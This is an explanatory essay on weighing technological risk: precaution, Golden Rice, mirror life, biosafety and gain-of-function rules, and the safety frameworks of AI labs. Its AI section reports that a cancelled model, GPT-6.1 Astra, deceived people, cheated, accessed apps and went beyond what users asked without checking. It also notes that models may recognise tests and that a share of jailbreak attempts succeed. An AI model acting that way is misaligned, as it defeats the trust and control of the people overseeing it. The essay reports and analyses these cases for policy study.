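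The philosopher Max More proposed a similar rule in 2004. *The Proactionary Principle*, from the Extropy Institute, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. They must rely on science rather than public perception, keep measures proportionate to the size and probability of the harm, and count the opportunities lost to a restriction. He also wanted people to judge natural and technological risks by the same standard, so a disease that a new drug might cure counts as a harm even though no company caused it.

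Each side therefore places the burden of proof on the other. Their positions may depend on what they stand to gain or lose. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, point out that companies extracting fossil fuels collect the gains without bearing all the harm from contamination, whereas people worried about their water have reason to wait for more certainty. Self-interest does not make either side wrong, but it is a reason to ask who would be harmed by a mistake.

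### Golden Rice and the cost of delay

Supporters of innovation often cite Golden Rice as proof that caution can lead to deaths. In 2000, a team led by the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer reported engineering rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of this vitamin blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. More than two decades later, very few farmers have grown the rice. The Philippines approved commercial cultivation in 2021, but an appeal court halted it in April 2024 because of conflicting scientific views about the rice's safety.

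The most quoted estimate of the loss comes from the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, who calculated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because Golden Rice was delayed for a decade. They combined an earlier estimate of how much the rice could improve health with a model of officials waiting for information before an irreversible decision. Working backwards, they found that the officials must have valued the risks at $199 million a year or more, which they took as a sign of the opponents' influence.

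That result depends on how much good the rice would have done. Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated in 2006 that it could reduce the harm from vitamin A deficiency in India by 59% under optimistic assumptions, but by only 9% under pessimistic ones. The estimates differed mostly because of assumptions about how many people would eat the rice and how much vitamin A they would get from it.

Critics also dispute that caution delayed golden rice. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued that the rice was not ready. Early versions contained little beta-carotene, and a later one yielded less in Philippine trials than the varieties farmers already grew. Meanwhile, vitamin A capsules and other programmes had reduced deficiency among Filipino children from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008. The science writer Ed Regis replied that regulations had slowed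 the breeding, because scientists needed permission for steps that ordinary plant breeders take freely. He blamed these rules more than the protesters, who destroyed a trial field in 2013.

If breeding problems would have taken up half of that decade anyway, the loss from caution falls to about 0.7 million years of life, and pessimistic assumptions about the benefits would reduce it much further. But even a small fraction of the original figure is a serious loss. The officials who demanded more evidence about the rice did not have to show that waiting was safe for children deficient in vitamin A, which is the kind of one-sided accounting Sunstein criticises.

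### What waiting is worth

Waiting can still be the best choice if people use the time to learn something. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this in 1974, using the example of developing a natural area that nobody could later restore. Someone who asks only whether development is worthwhile on average overlooks the option of leaving the land alone for now and deciding later with better information. Keeping the choice open has value even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

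Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of bringing society a benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. Delaying it by a year would reduce the benefit from 100 to 90.

| Choice | Result if the technology is good | Result if it is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy at once, with no way to recall it | 100 | −1,000 | −10 |
| Deploy at once, with a recall that limits harm to 100 | 100 | −100 | 80 |
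| Wait a year, learn the truth, then decide | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then deploy | 90 | −1,000 | −19 |

If society must deploy the technology now or never, rejecting it is slightly better. But waiting is worth 81, because society gets nearly all the benefit and avoids the harm. The case for waiting also depends much less on the exact probability of harm. If that probability were 9% instead of 10%, deploying at once would have a small positive value, and few real risk estimates are precise enough to distinguish the two. But waiting to learn whether the technology is harmful is better than deploying it without a recall whenever the probability of harm is above about 1%.

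A year of tests rarely shows for certain whether a technology is harmful. If the tests caught half of all harmful technologies and never rejected a good one, waiting would be worth 81 − 50, or 31. Waiting would still be better than a permanent ban if they caught only about one harmful technology in five. If the tests revealed nothing, waiting would only reduce the value of deploying. Even with a recall available, that value would fall from 80 to 71.

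Much of the disagreement between precaution and permissionless innovation therefore depends on whether people can learn about a technology without deploying it. Thierer's case is strongest for products such as websites, whose problems appear only when people use them and whose makers can fix them quickly. A drug maker, by contrast, can learn much from 3,000 volunteers before selling to millions. Sunstein accepted a version of this argument in later work, where he defended narrower precautionary rules for catastrophic and irreversible harms, partly because of the value of keeping options open.

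Refusing to deploy a technology can also cause irreversible harm. A child who goes blind during a year of delay will not benefit from what regulators learn in that time, so any estimate of the harm from waiting has to include permanent losses.

### Keeping mistakes cheap to correct

David Collingridge, who described the dilemma of control, did not expect forecasts to improve enough to solve it. He advised decision-makers to assume that some of their choices would be wrong and to favor ones they could correct. He preferred choices whose errors would show up quickly, do limited damage before then and cost little to fix. He also wanted people to keep alternatives available to switch to.

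In the numerical example, a reliable recall turns a bad bet into one worth 80, almost as much as learning the truth in advance would be worth. Here the rule has a practical advantage over both kinds of burden of proof, because nobody has to predict which harm will occur. Being able to restore an old version within a day protects a chatbot developer against many faults that its tests missed.

This protection depends on the recall working. If the recall had only a 50% chance of working, the value of deploying at once would fall from 80 to 35. A recall is also less useful when harms appear slowly. Asbestos took decades to kill, so a company that had kept the power to withdraw it would not have known that it needed to. Technologies that are useful because they spread, such as open-weight models and self-propagating gene drives, fail Collingridge's test however good the evidence of their benefits.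 A decision maker who followed his rule strictly would give up large benefits to avoid a mistake that could not be undone.

Restrictions can also be judged by how easily they can be reversed. The NIH could easily loosen its rules on recombinant DNA as evidence arrived, but a ban that also stops research is much harder to reverse.

### The warning about mirror life

Mirror life is a hard case for all these rules because the feared harm is extreme and nobody can safely observe it. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. It could not evolve from existing life, so it would exist only if someone made it.

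*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) argues that mirror bacteria should not be created unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The 38 scientists who published it in *Science* that December expect that nobody will be able to make mirror bacteria for at least a decade. Some of them had hoped to do so, and Kate Adamala had shared a 2019 US government grant to explore the technology.

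Immune cells detect bacteria using receptors that fit molecules of a particular handedness, so they might not detect mirror bacteria, whose molecules have the opposite handedness. The immune system clears the ordinary bacteria that regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, but mirror bacteria that got in might keep multiplying.

Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using some foods, but common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, which exist in many natural environments. Adamala and colleagues therefore cannot rule out mirror bacteria spreading through many ecosystems and killing a large share of plant and animal species, including people. They doubt that built-in weaknesses would give enough protection,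 because bacteria can evolve, people make mistakes, and someone could later remove the safeguards. New antibiotics might protect some patients but could not treat whole ecosystems.

This is an argument from mechanism. Researchers have tested parts of it and found, for example, that mirror proteins resist being cut into the pieces that immune cells need for a full response. Nobody has tested its conclusion, because that would require the organism itself.

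The group tried to make up for this by looking for mistakes. In 2022, the gene-drive researcher Kevin Esvelt took his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). Relman asked leading ecologists and immunologists, and none could find a flaw in the argument. Timothy Hand, an immunologist who joined later, at first saw no problem because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after considering the earlier steps that trigger antibody production.

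These conversions are some evidence, because the people involved had reasons to hope for the opposite conclusion. But experts who share a theory can also share its errors, and reading and argument cannot replace an experiment. Open Philanthropy, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, had also funded Esvelt's early research on the question.

### Objections to the warning

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria would survive. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he argues that they would be at a severe disadvantage against natural competitors. He thinks the alarm is premature and compares it to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond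 present science. Zhu worries that fear of them will hold back useful work.

Other objections concern the immune system. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, note that the anthrax bacterium has an outer coat made partly of mirror-form building blocks, and that an experimental vaccine produced antibodies against it. Mammals would therefore not be completely defenceless, although the antibodies formed without the cells that normally strengthen such a response. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to mirror bacteria, adds that some of the body's natural antibiotics do not depend on handedness, but it is unclear what would prompt the body to produce them if it failed to detect the bacteria in the first place.

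Imperiale and Casadevall also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist. Biologists cannot grow an estimated 99% of microbes with current methods, and some of these might need mirror nutrients. If natural life already copes with such organisms, laboratory-made ones might be less dangerous. There is no evidence that mirror microbes exist, but looking for them would be a way to learn about the risk without making any.

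These objections make the worst case less certain but don't show it to be impossible. Ellington may well be right about competition, but invasive species often thrive because nothing eats them, even when they are badly suited to some of the local food.

### What scientific bodies recommended

The German government's expert committee on biological safety reviewed the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Think Global Health reports that during and after that year's Asilomar anniversary meeting, researchers and funders signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells.

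WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes catastrophic harm as plausible and the foreseeable benefits as few. WHO repeats the scientists' call not to create mirror organisms but does not issue its own ban. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international action, such as a dedicated forum to agree on "red lines", well before anyone can make a mirror organism.

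Most of these bodies distinguish mirror organisms from single mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. The molecules break down slowly in the body and could be used in longer-lasting drugs. According to the UK government's *Mirror life*, this distinction was the main theme of an expert meeting the government held in January 2025, because rules that ignored it could block useful medicines.

### How the rules apply to mirror life

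For mirror organisms, rules that usually conflict give nearly the same answer. The Rio version of the precautionary principle favors a ban because the threat is serious and irreversible and stopping would cost little. The signatories do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, so a ban would close no factories and end few careers. A ban also easily passes Steel's consistency test, because mirror bacteria could plausibly cause a catastrophe and there is no comparable way for their absence to cause one.

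A cost-benefit calculation supports the same conclusion unless catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The main proposed use for mirror bacteria is to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can already make by other means. If the extra convenience were worth 100 units and a global catastrophe did 100 million units of harm, making the bacteria would do more expected harm than good if the chance of catastrophe were above one in a million. Even if someone gave only a one-in-ten chance to each of four steps (the bacteria escape, survive outside, infect many species and defeat every countermeasure), the combined chance would be one in 10,000, a hundred times that threshold. Anyone relying on an argument that the risk is below one in a million would also need to be very confident that the argument contains no mistake.

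Even More's rule could support this restriction, since it requires measures in proportion to the size and probability of the harm and an account of what people would lose. People would lose less under this restriction than under a ban on transistors, the comparison Ellington makes and the natural objection from this side. A ban on transistors would have deprived the world of modern computing, which had no substitute, while there are substitutes for what mirror bacteria would provide. People can also repair most of the damage from cybercrime, but could not do the same for damage from mirror bacteria.

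The strong version of the precautionary principle is stricter than the others. Imperiale and Casadevall acknowledge that nobody knows the long-term effects of very stable mirror proteins in the body or the environment. Under the Wingspread wording, drug developers might therefore have to prove that the molecules are harmless before using them, even though the scientists who warned of the danger want that research to continue. This would harm patients who need the drugs. Steel's efficiency test avoids this by favouring a ban on mirror organisms alone, if that is enough to prevent the catastrophe.

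Lean, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, observe that the scientists' proposal goes beyond ordinary precaution because it would restrict some of the research that leads to a dangerous technology before the technology exists. Collingridge thought that control was easy at this early stage but knowledge was scarce. In this case, researchers can gain some of the missing knowledge while they wait by testing how immune cells respond to mirror molecules. The restrictions can be lifted if the results are reassuring, whereas nobody could reverse the escape of a mirror bacterium.

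The hardest decision concerns mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and mirror versions could produce mirror drugs more efficiently than chemists can. Adamala and others would not build them, because they think the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu sees a fundamental gap between a mirror ribosome and a mirror cell, and wants to develop the ribosomes for medicine. A speaker at GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) argued for clear, narrow red lines rather than sweeping global frameworks, but a narrow line is safe only if it is drawn early enough to leave time to react.

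None of the rules can settle whether to build a mirror ribosome unless we know how far it is from a mirror cell. If Zhu is right, people could build the ribosome, learn from it and still stop there, but if Adamala is right, building it would lose most of the time that a ban is meant to protect. Chemists may make the choice easier by finding cheaper ways to produce mirror proteins without ribosomes, because patients would then lose less by waiting.

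## Who decides on release: safety protocols and law

A rule for weighing evidence has an effect only if someone has the authority to apply it. The protocols that give people this authority differ in what triggers an assessment, who carries it out, who can refuse approval, and what happens if someone breaks the rules. In biology, a committee often has to approve an experiment before it starts, and a government funder can refuse to pay for it. AI companies mostly assess their own models and decide for themselves whether to release them.

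### Biosafety levels and institutional review

American laboratories follow the principle that biologists adopted at Asilomar, which is to match containment to the estimated risk. They use four biosafety levels.

| Level | Typical organism | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Lab coats, handwashing, no food |
| 2 | *Salmonella*, which causes a disease that doctors can usually treat | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates droplets |
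| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium, which spreads through the air | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards, all open work in cabinets |
| 4 | Ebola virus | An isolated area, full-body suits with their own air supply, a shower on leaving |

An institution that accepts NIH money for work with recombinant DNA must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution. A researcher describes the planned experiment, and the committee assesses the risk, sets the containment level and can refuse permission. A few kinds of experiment also need the NIH's approval. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding, but a company that takes no federal money can ignore most of them. The main exception is for listed organisms and toxins that are especially dangerous, such as the anthrax bacterium. Anyone who keeps these must register with the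 government and accept inspections, whoever pays for the work, and can go to prison for breaking the rules.

Biosafety committees mainly decide how a laboratory should do an experiment. They are less suited to deciding whether anyone should do it, because most of their members work for the institution that would receive the grant, while a pandemic would mostly harm people elsewhere.

### Gain-of-function policy since 2014

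The federal government took over that decision in October 2014, when it paused funding for experiments that researchers could expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services began reviewing research likely to create an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. But the agency funding the research chose which proposals to refer to the department, and over the following years it referred only a handful.

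In May 2024, the White House published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. Researchers would first check whether their own work fell into one of two categories. If someone could misuse the results to cause serious harm, the institution and the funding agency would review the plan. If the work was likely to make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic, the agency's parent department would review it as well.

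On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The replacement, *U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came in late July 2026, almost eleven months after the deadline. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called it the first "explicit prohibition" on such research (Salgado, 2026, *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*).

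A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), describes the main changes. The policy appears to cover every pathogen, where earlier rules covered mainly those that could cause a pandemic. The government will not fund seven kinds of experiment, including those that make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading the immune system. The funding ban also covers mirror life and the revival of extinct pathogens, so a team could no longer get federal money to rebuild the 1918 influenza virus. An independent board, instead of the funding agencies, will review other work that might qualify. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and any new federal life-science funding for up to five years.

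These rules are much firmer than the earlier ones about who can refuse approval and what happens to violators, but they are vague about what triggers a review. Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told 虎嗅网's source that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease. Experts quoted in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) warn that it could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. Some evidence supports these worries. Of the 40 projects that agencies suspended in 2025, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and all 40 remain suspended under the new policy.

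Agencies had 120 days to issue detailed guidance, which put the deadline in late November 2026. Even clear guidance would not cover privately funded research, because the government can attach conditions only to its own money. The administration wants to cover private work too, but Congress would have to pass a law.

### Anthropic's 2023 policy

AI developers do not depend on public grants, so the US government cannot control them by withholding money. Most have written their own rules. Anthropic published the first, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research institute.

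Anthropic loosely modelled its policy on biosafety levels. The policy paired each capability threshold with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the threshold. The assessment was unusually important because a single finding could stop the company's main business.

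After a year, Anthropic reported its first breaches in its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of its three-monthly tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible, and it deserves credit for publishing them. It also extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That may have been sensible, but Anthropic was relaxing a rule it had written itself, after judging its own breach of that rule.

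In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, though it had not found that the model was dangerous. The safeguards included software that blocks dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had amended its safety policy so that the protection against theft no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

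### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains why in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks the old policy was valuable because it made Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for weapons. This required many teams to cooperate, and a public goal helped to make them do it.

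But Karnofsky thinks the next level was out of reach. People generally took it to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought the company might need that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection so quickly without slowing development, perhaps for years. He also thinks some rivals would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. Anthropic would then lose influence over how AI develops, and the world might be no safer.

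Another reason is that the evidence can be inconclusive. Nine months after activating the safeguards, and after paying for a large randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky describes a wide "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. He argues that if a company paused in this zone, outsiders would probably think it was raising a false alarm.

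He also describes how the pause distorted the assessments. Staff knew that declaring a model over the next threshold could badly damage the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it was not. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Two weeks before version 3, however, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Version 3 replaced that threshold with a higher one.

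In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and any internal ones that could pose significant extra risk, and explains why Anthropic decided to proceed. Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest because no conclusion automatically requires the company to stop. A separate roadmap lists public but nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and presents the stricter ones as recommendations for the whole industry.

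Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning because it would have been costly, while few people may react to a report that admits to high risk but defends the release. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They argue that if no company can safely stop alone, then by its own logic Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

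Williams and Freund are nevertheless fairly positive overall, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They think it is better to admit this openly than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour. Their argument is convincing with regard to honesty. But the pressure Karnofsky describes came from combining a severe consequence with an assessor who would suffer it. Anthropic removed the consequence, when it could instead have given the assessment to someone else.

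### Safety cases

A capability threshold defines when a developer should act but not how much protection is enough. A safety case is meant to fill this gap with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim might be that a chatbot will not enable a novice to make a biological weapon. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, for instance that the safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests and that staff will notice any new way around them. The developer would then give evidence for each, so that a reviewer can see which claim has the weakest support.

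Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Before an operator can run an installation, it has to persuade the regulator that it is safe. Safety cases can be badly wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 on board. The inquiry found that the engineers who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft must be safe because it had a long record of service, and had missed a serious fire hazard.

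OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, offers a possible remedy for this kind of complacency. It proposes that teams write a structured safety document before any large run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone else on the team has to look for holes in the argument and write a dissent. Senior managers then review both documents, and any one of them can veto the run.

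OpenAI calls true safety cases an aspiration, because each new generation of models can behave unexpectedly. AI developers often have only test results, and the model may have recognised the tests, whereas aircraft engineers can usually calculate how a part will fail. The veto is also less independent than it looks, because everyone who holds it works for the company.

### The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks

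OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses on severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, substantially revised in September 2025, uses "critical capability levels". The company runs tests designed to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels, and reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one.

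| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Abilities related to chemical and biological weapons, sabotage or automated AI research, and regular Risk Reports | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Abilities related to weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or AI research |
| Assessor | Staff, with outside review required in a few cases | Staff, who report to an internal Safety Advisory Group | Staff, sometimes with outside testers |
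| Who can say no | Management, and in some cases the board and an outside trust | Management, and a safety committee of the nonprofit's board | Internal governance bodies |

OpenAI's advisory group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide whether to release the model (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). The nonprofit's committee can halt a release even if the leaders approve it. This power comes partly from promises OpenAI made in 2025 to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to be satisfied with the company's restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, argues that the nonprofit must now answer for the decisions that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

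None of the frameworks sets a penalty for breaking it. Anthropic has an outside reviewer check each year whether it followed its main procedures, and its staff can report violations anonymously, but the main consequence of a violation is embarrassment for the company.

OpenAI has also said it is rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023. The rewrite followed a disputed reorganisation. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Outsiders could not easily establish who carries out the assessments.

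### Two decisions about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached its framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model in every training run and test. The new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A week later, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

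On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. In expert tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer. OpenAI released Astra two days later, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers. It judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59%, so safety depends heavily on other safeguards, such as software that checks requests separately.

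The framework clearly led OpenAI to delay a valuable product and spend heavily on security. But less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release, and OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, also decided when its safeguards were good enough.

On 28 September, however, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked without checking with them. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human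 help. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

This cancellation is the best evidence so far that a company's own assessors can stop a release. The reason was the model's behaviour rather than its abilities, since OpenAI had already released a model with Critical abilities. After the over-agreeable GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI had said it would consider blocking models for deception, and in this case it did. But one cancelled release does not show how reliable the process is. Outsiders cannot tell how many other models narrowly passed, or whether a team under more commercial pressure would have made the same decision.

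### Marginal risk as a reason to release

Competition also affects how much risk a company accepts. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic can justify a release partly by its low marginal risk, but the Risk Report must then be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company.

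The argument is sound in simple cases. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to carry out a certain attack, a company that withholds an equally capable one prevents little harm and denies people its benefits. But the rival may have used the same argument to justify its own release. Suppose that existing models create a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and that companies accept any release that raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. Ten releases that each raised it by the full tenth would bring it to about 2.6%. A limit on the total risk would prevent this, but no single company can enforce one.

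In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on a series of capability limits. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going past each one (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not say exactly where the limit would lie or what would count as passing.

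OpenAI suggested tracking capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely words, so lower is better. The measure is easy to compute and allows comparison across many models. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate.

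The two companies therefore agree that shared limits could help but disagree about what measure to base them on. A limit based on the wrong measure could encourage developers to build dangerous abilities in ways the measure does not detect. Neither company has proposed a way to bind rivals that refuse to join.

### Executive Order 14409

Governments can bind companies that would not volunteer, but the main federal measure in the United States deliberately keeps participation voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access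 to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition covers too few models, or if the review is too short. Thirty days is probably enough to run automated hacking tests, but not to repeat the eight-week Active Site trial. The review also concerns cyber abilities, so a model that helped people make pathogens but was poor at hacking might never qualify.

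The government has been less restrained in practice than the order suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, apparently a reference to the export controls on Mythos 5. Federal officials can therefore sometimes block access to a model, but in this case they used powers designed for another purpose, without a published standard that a developer could try to meet. Some members of Congress want an explicit power. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, from Rep. Lieu's office (August 2026), mentioned growing efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

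### State and European law

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that developers must obey.

| Law | Trigger | Assessor | Who can say no | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A new model from a large developer that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training | The developer | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
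| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same | The developer | The developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025 | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | The developer at first; the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

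Neither California nor New York can stop the release of an AI model in advance. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban and brought the law much closer to California's.

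The penalties also differ greatly in size. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is less than half an hour's revenue, while 3% of turnover is $600 million. European law therefore gives companies a much stronger financial reason to comply. One way to comply is to follow the Commission's code of practice, which includes sending the Commission a report on a model's risks and safeguards before release. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the law's obligations still apply to it.

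These laws have seen little enforcement so far, and none seems to have led to a fine by early December 2026. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. In California, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because those safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. The federal government has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act may not survive in their present form.

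The Midas Project's complaint shows how a law can turn a company's promises into duties, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will keep using its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law, and that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. California's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, far below the level OpenAI uses for severe harm. Separate documents are therefore partly a practical necessity, but they may also let a company abandon its more ambitious commitments without breaking the law.

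### Company assessors and outside assessors

The case for self-assessment is mostly practical. A company's own staff know the model best, can test it throughout training with its safeguards off, and can fix problems immediately. Anthropic argues that there are not yet enough established organisations to review every Risk Report. Involving outsiders also creates risks. Anthropic's models reached real companies' systems because of confusion between Anthropic and a contractor, and Meta disclosed a similar accident in August involving an independent testing company. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could attract hackers.

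Supporters of lighter regulation also worry that a compulsory review could delay a model that defenders need to repair their software, and that small developers could struggle more than large ones with the cost. These are reasonable objections to a slow or poorly designed review. They are weaker reasons to leave every decision to the company, since most of the people who would suffer from a mistake have no say in the decision.

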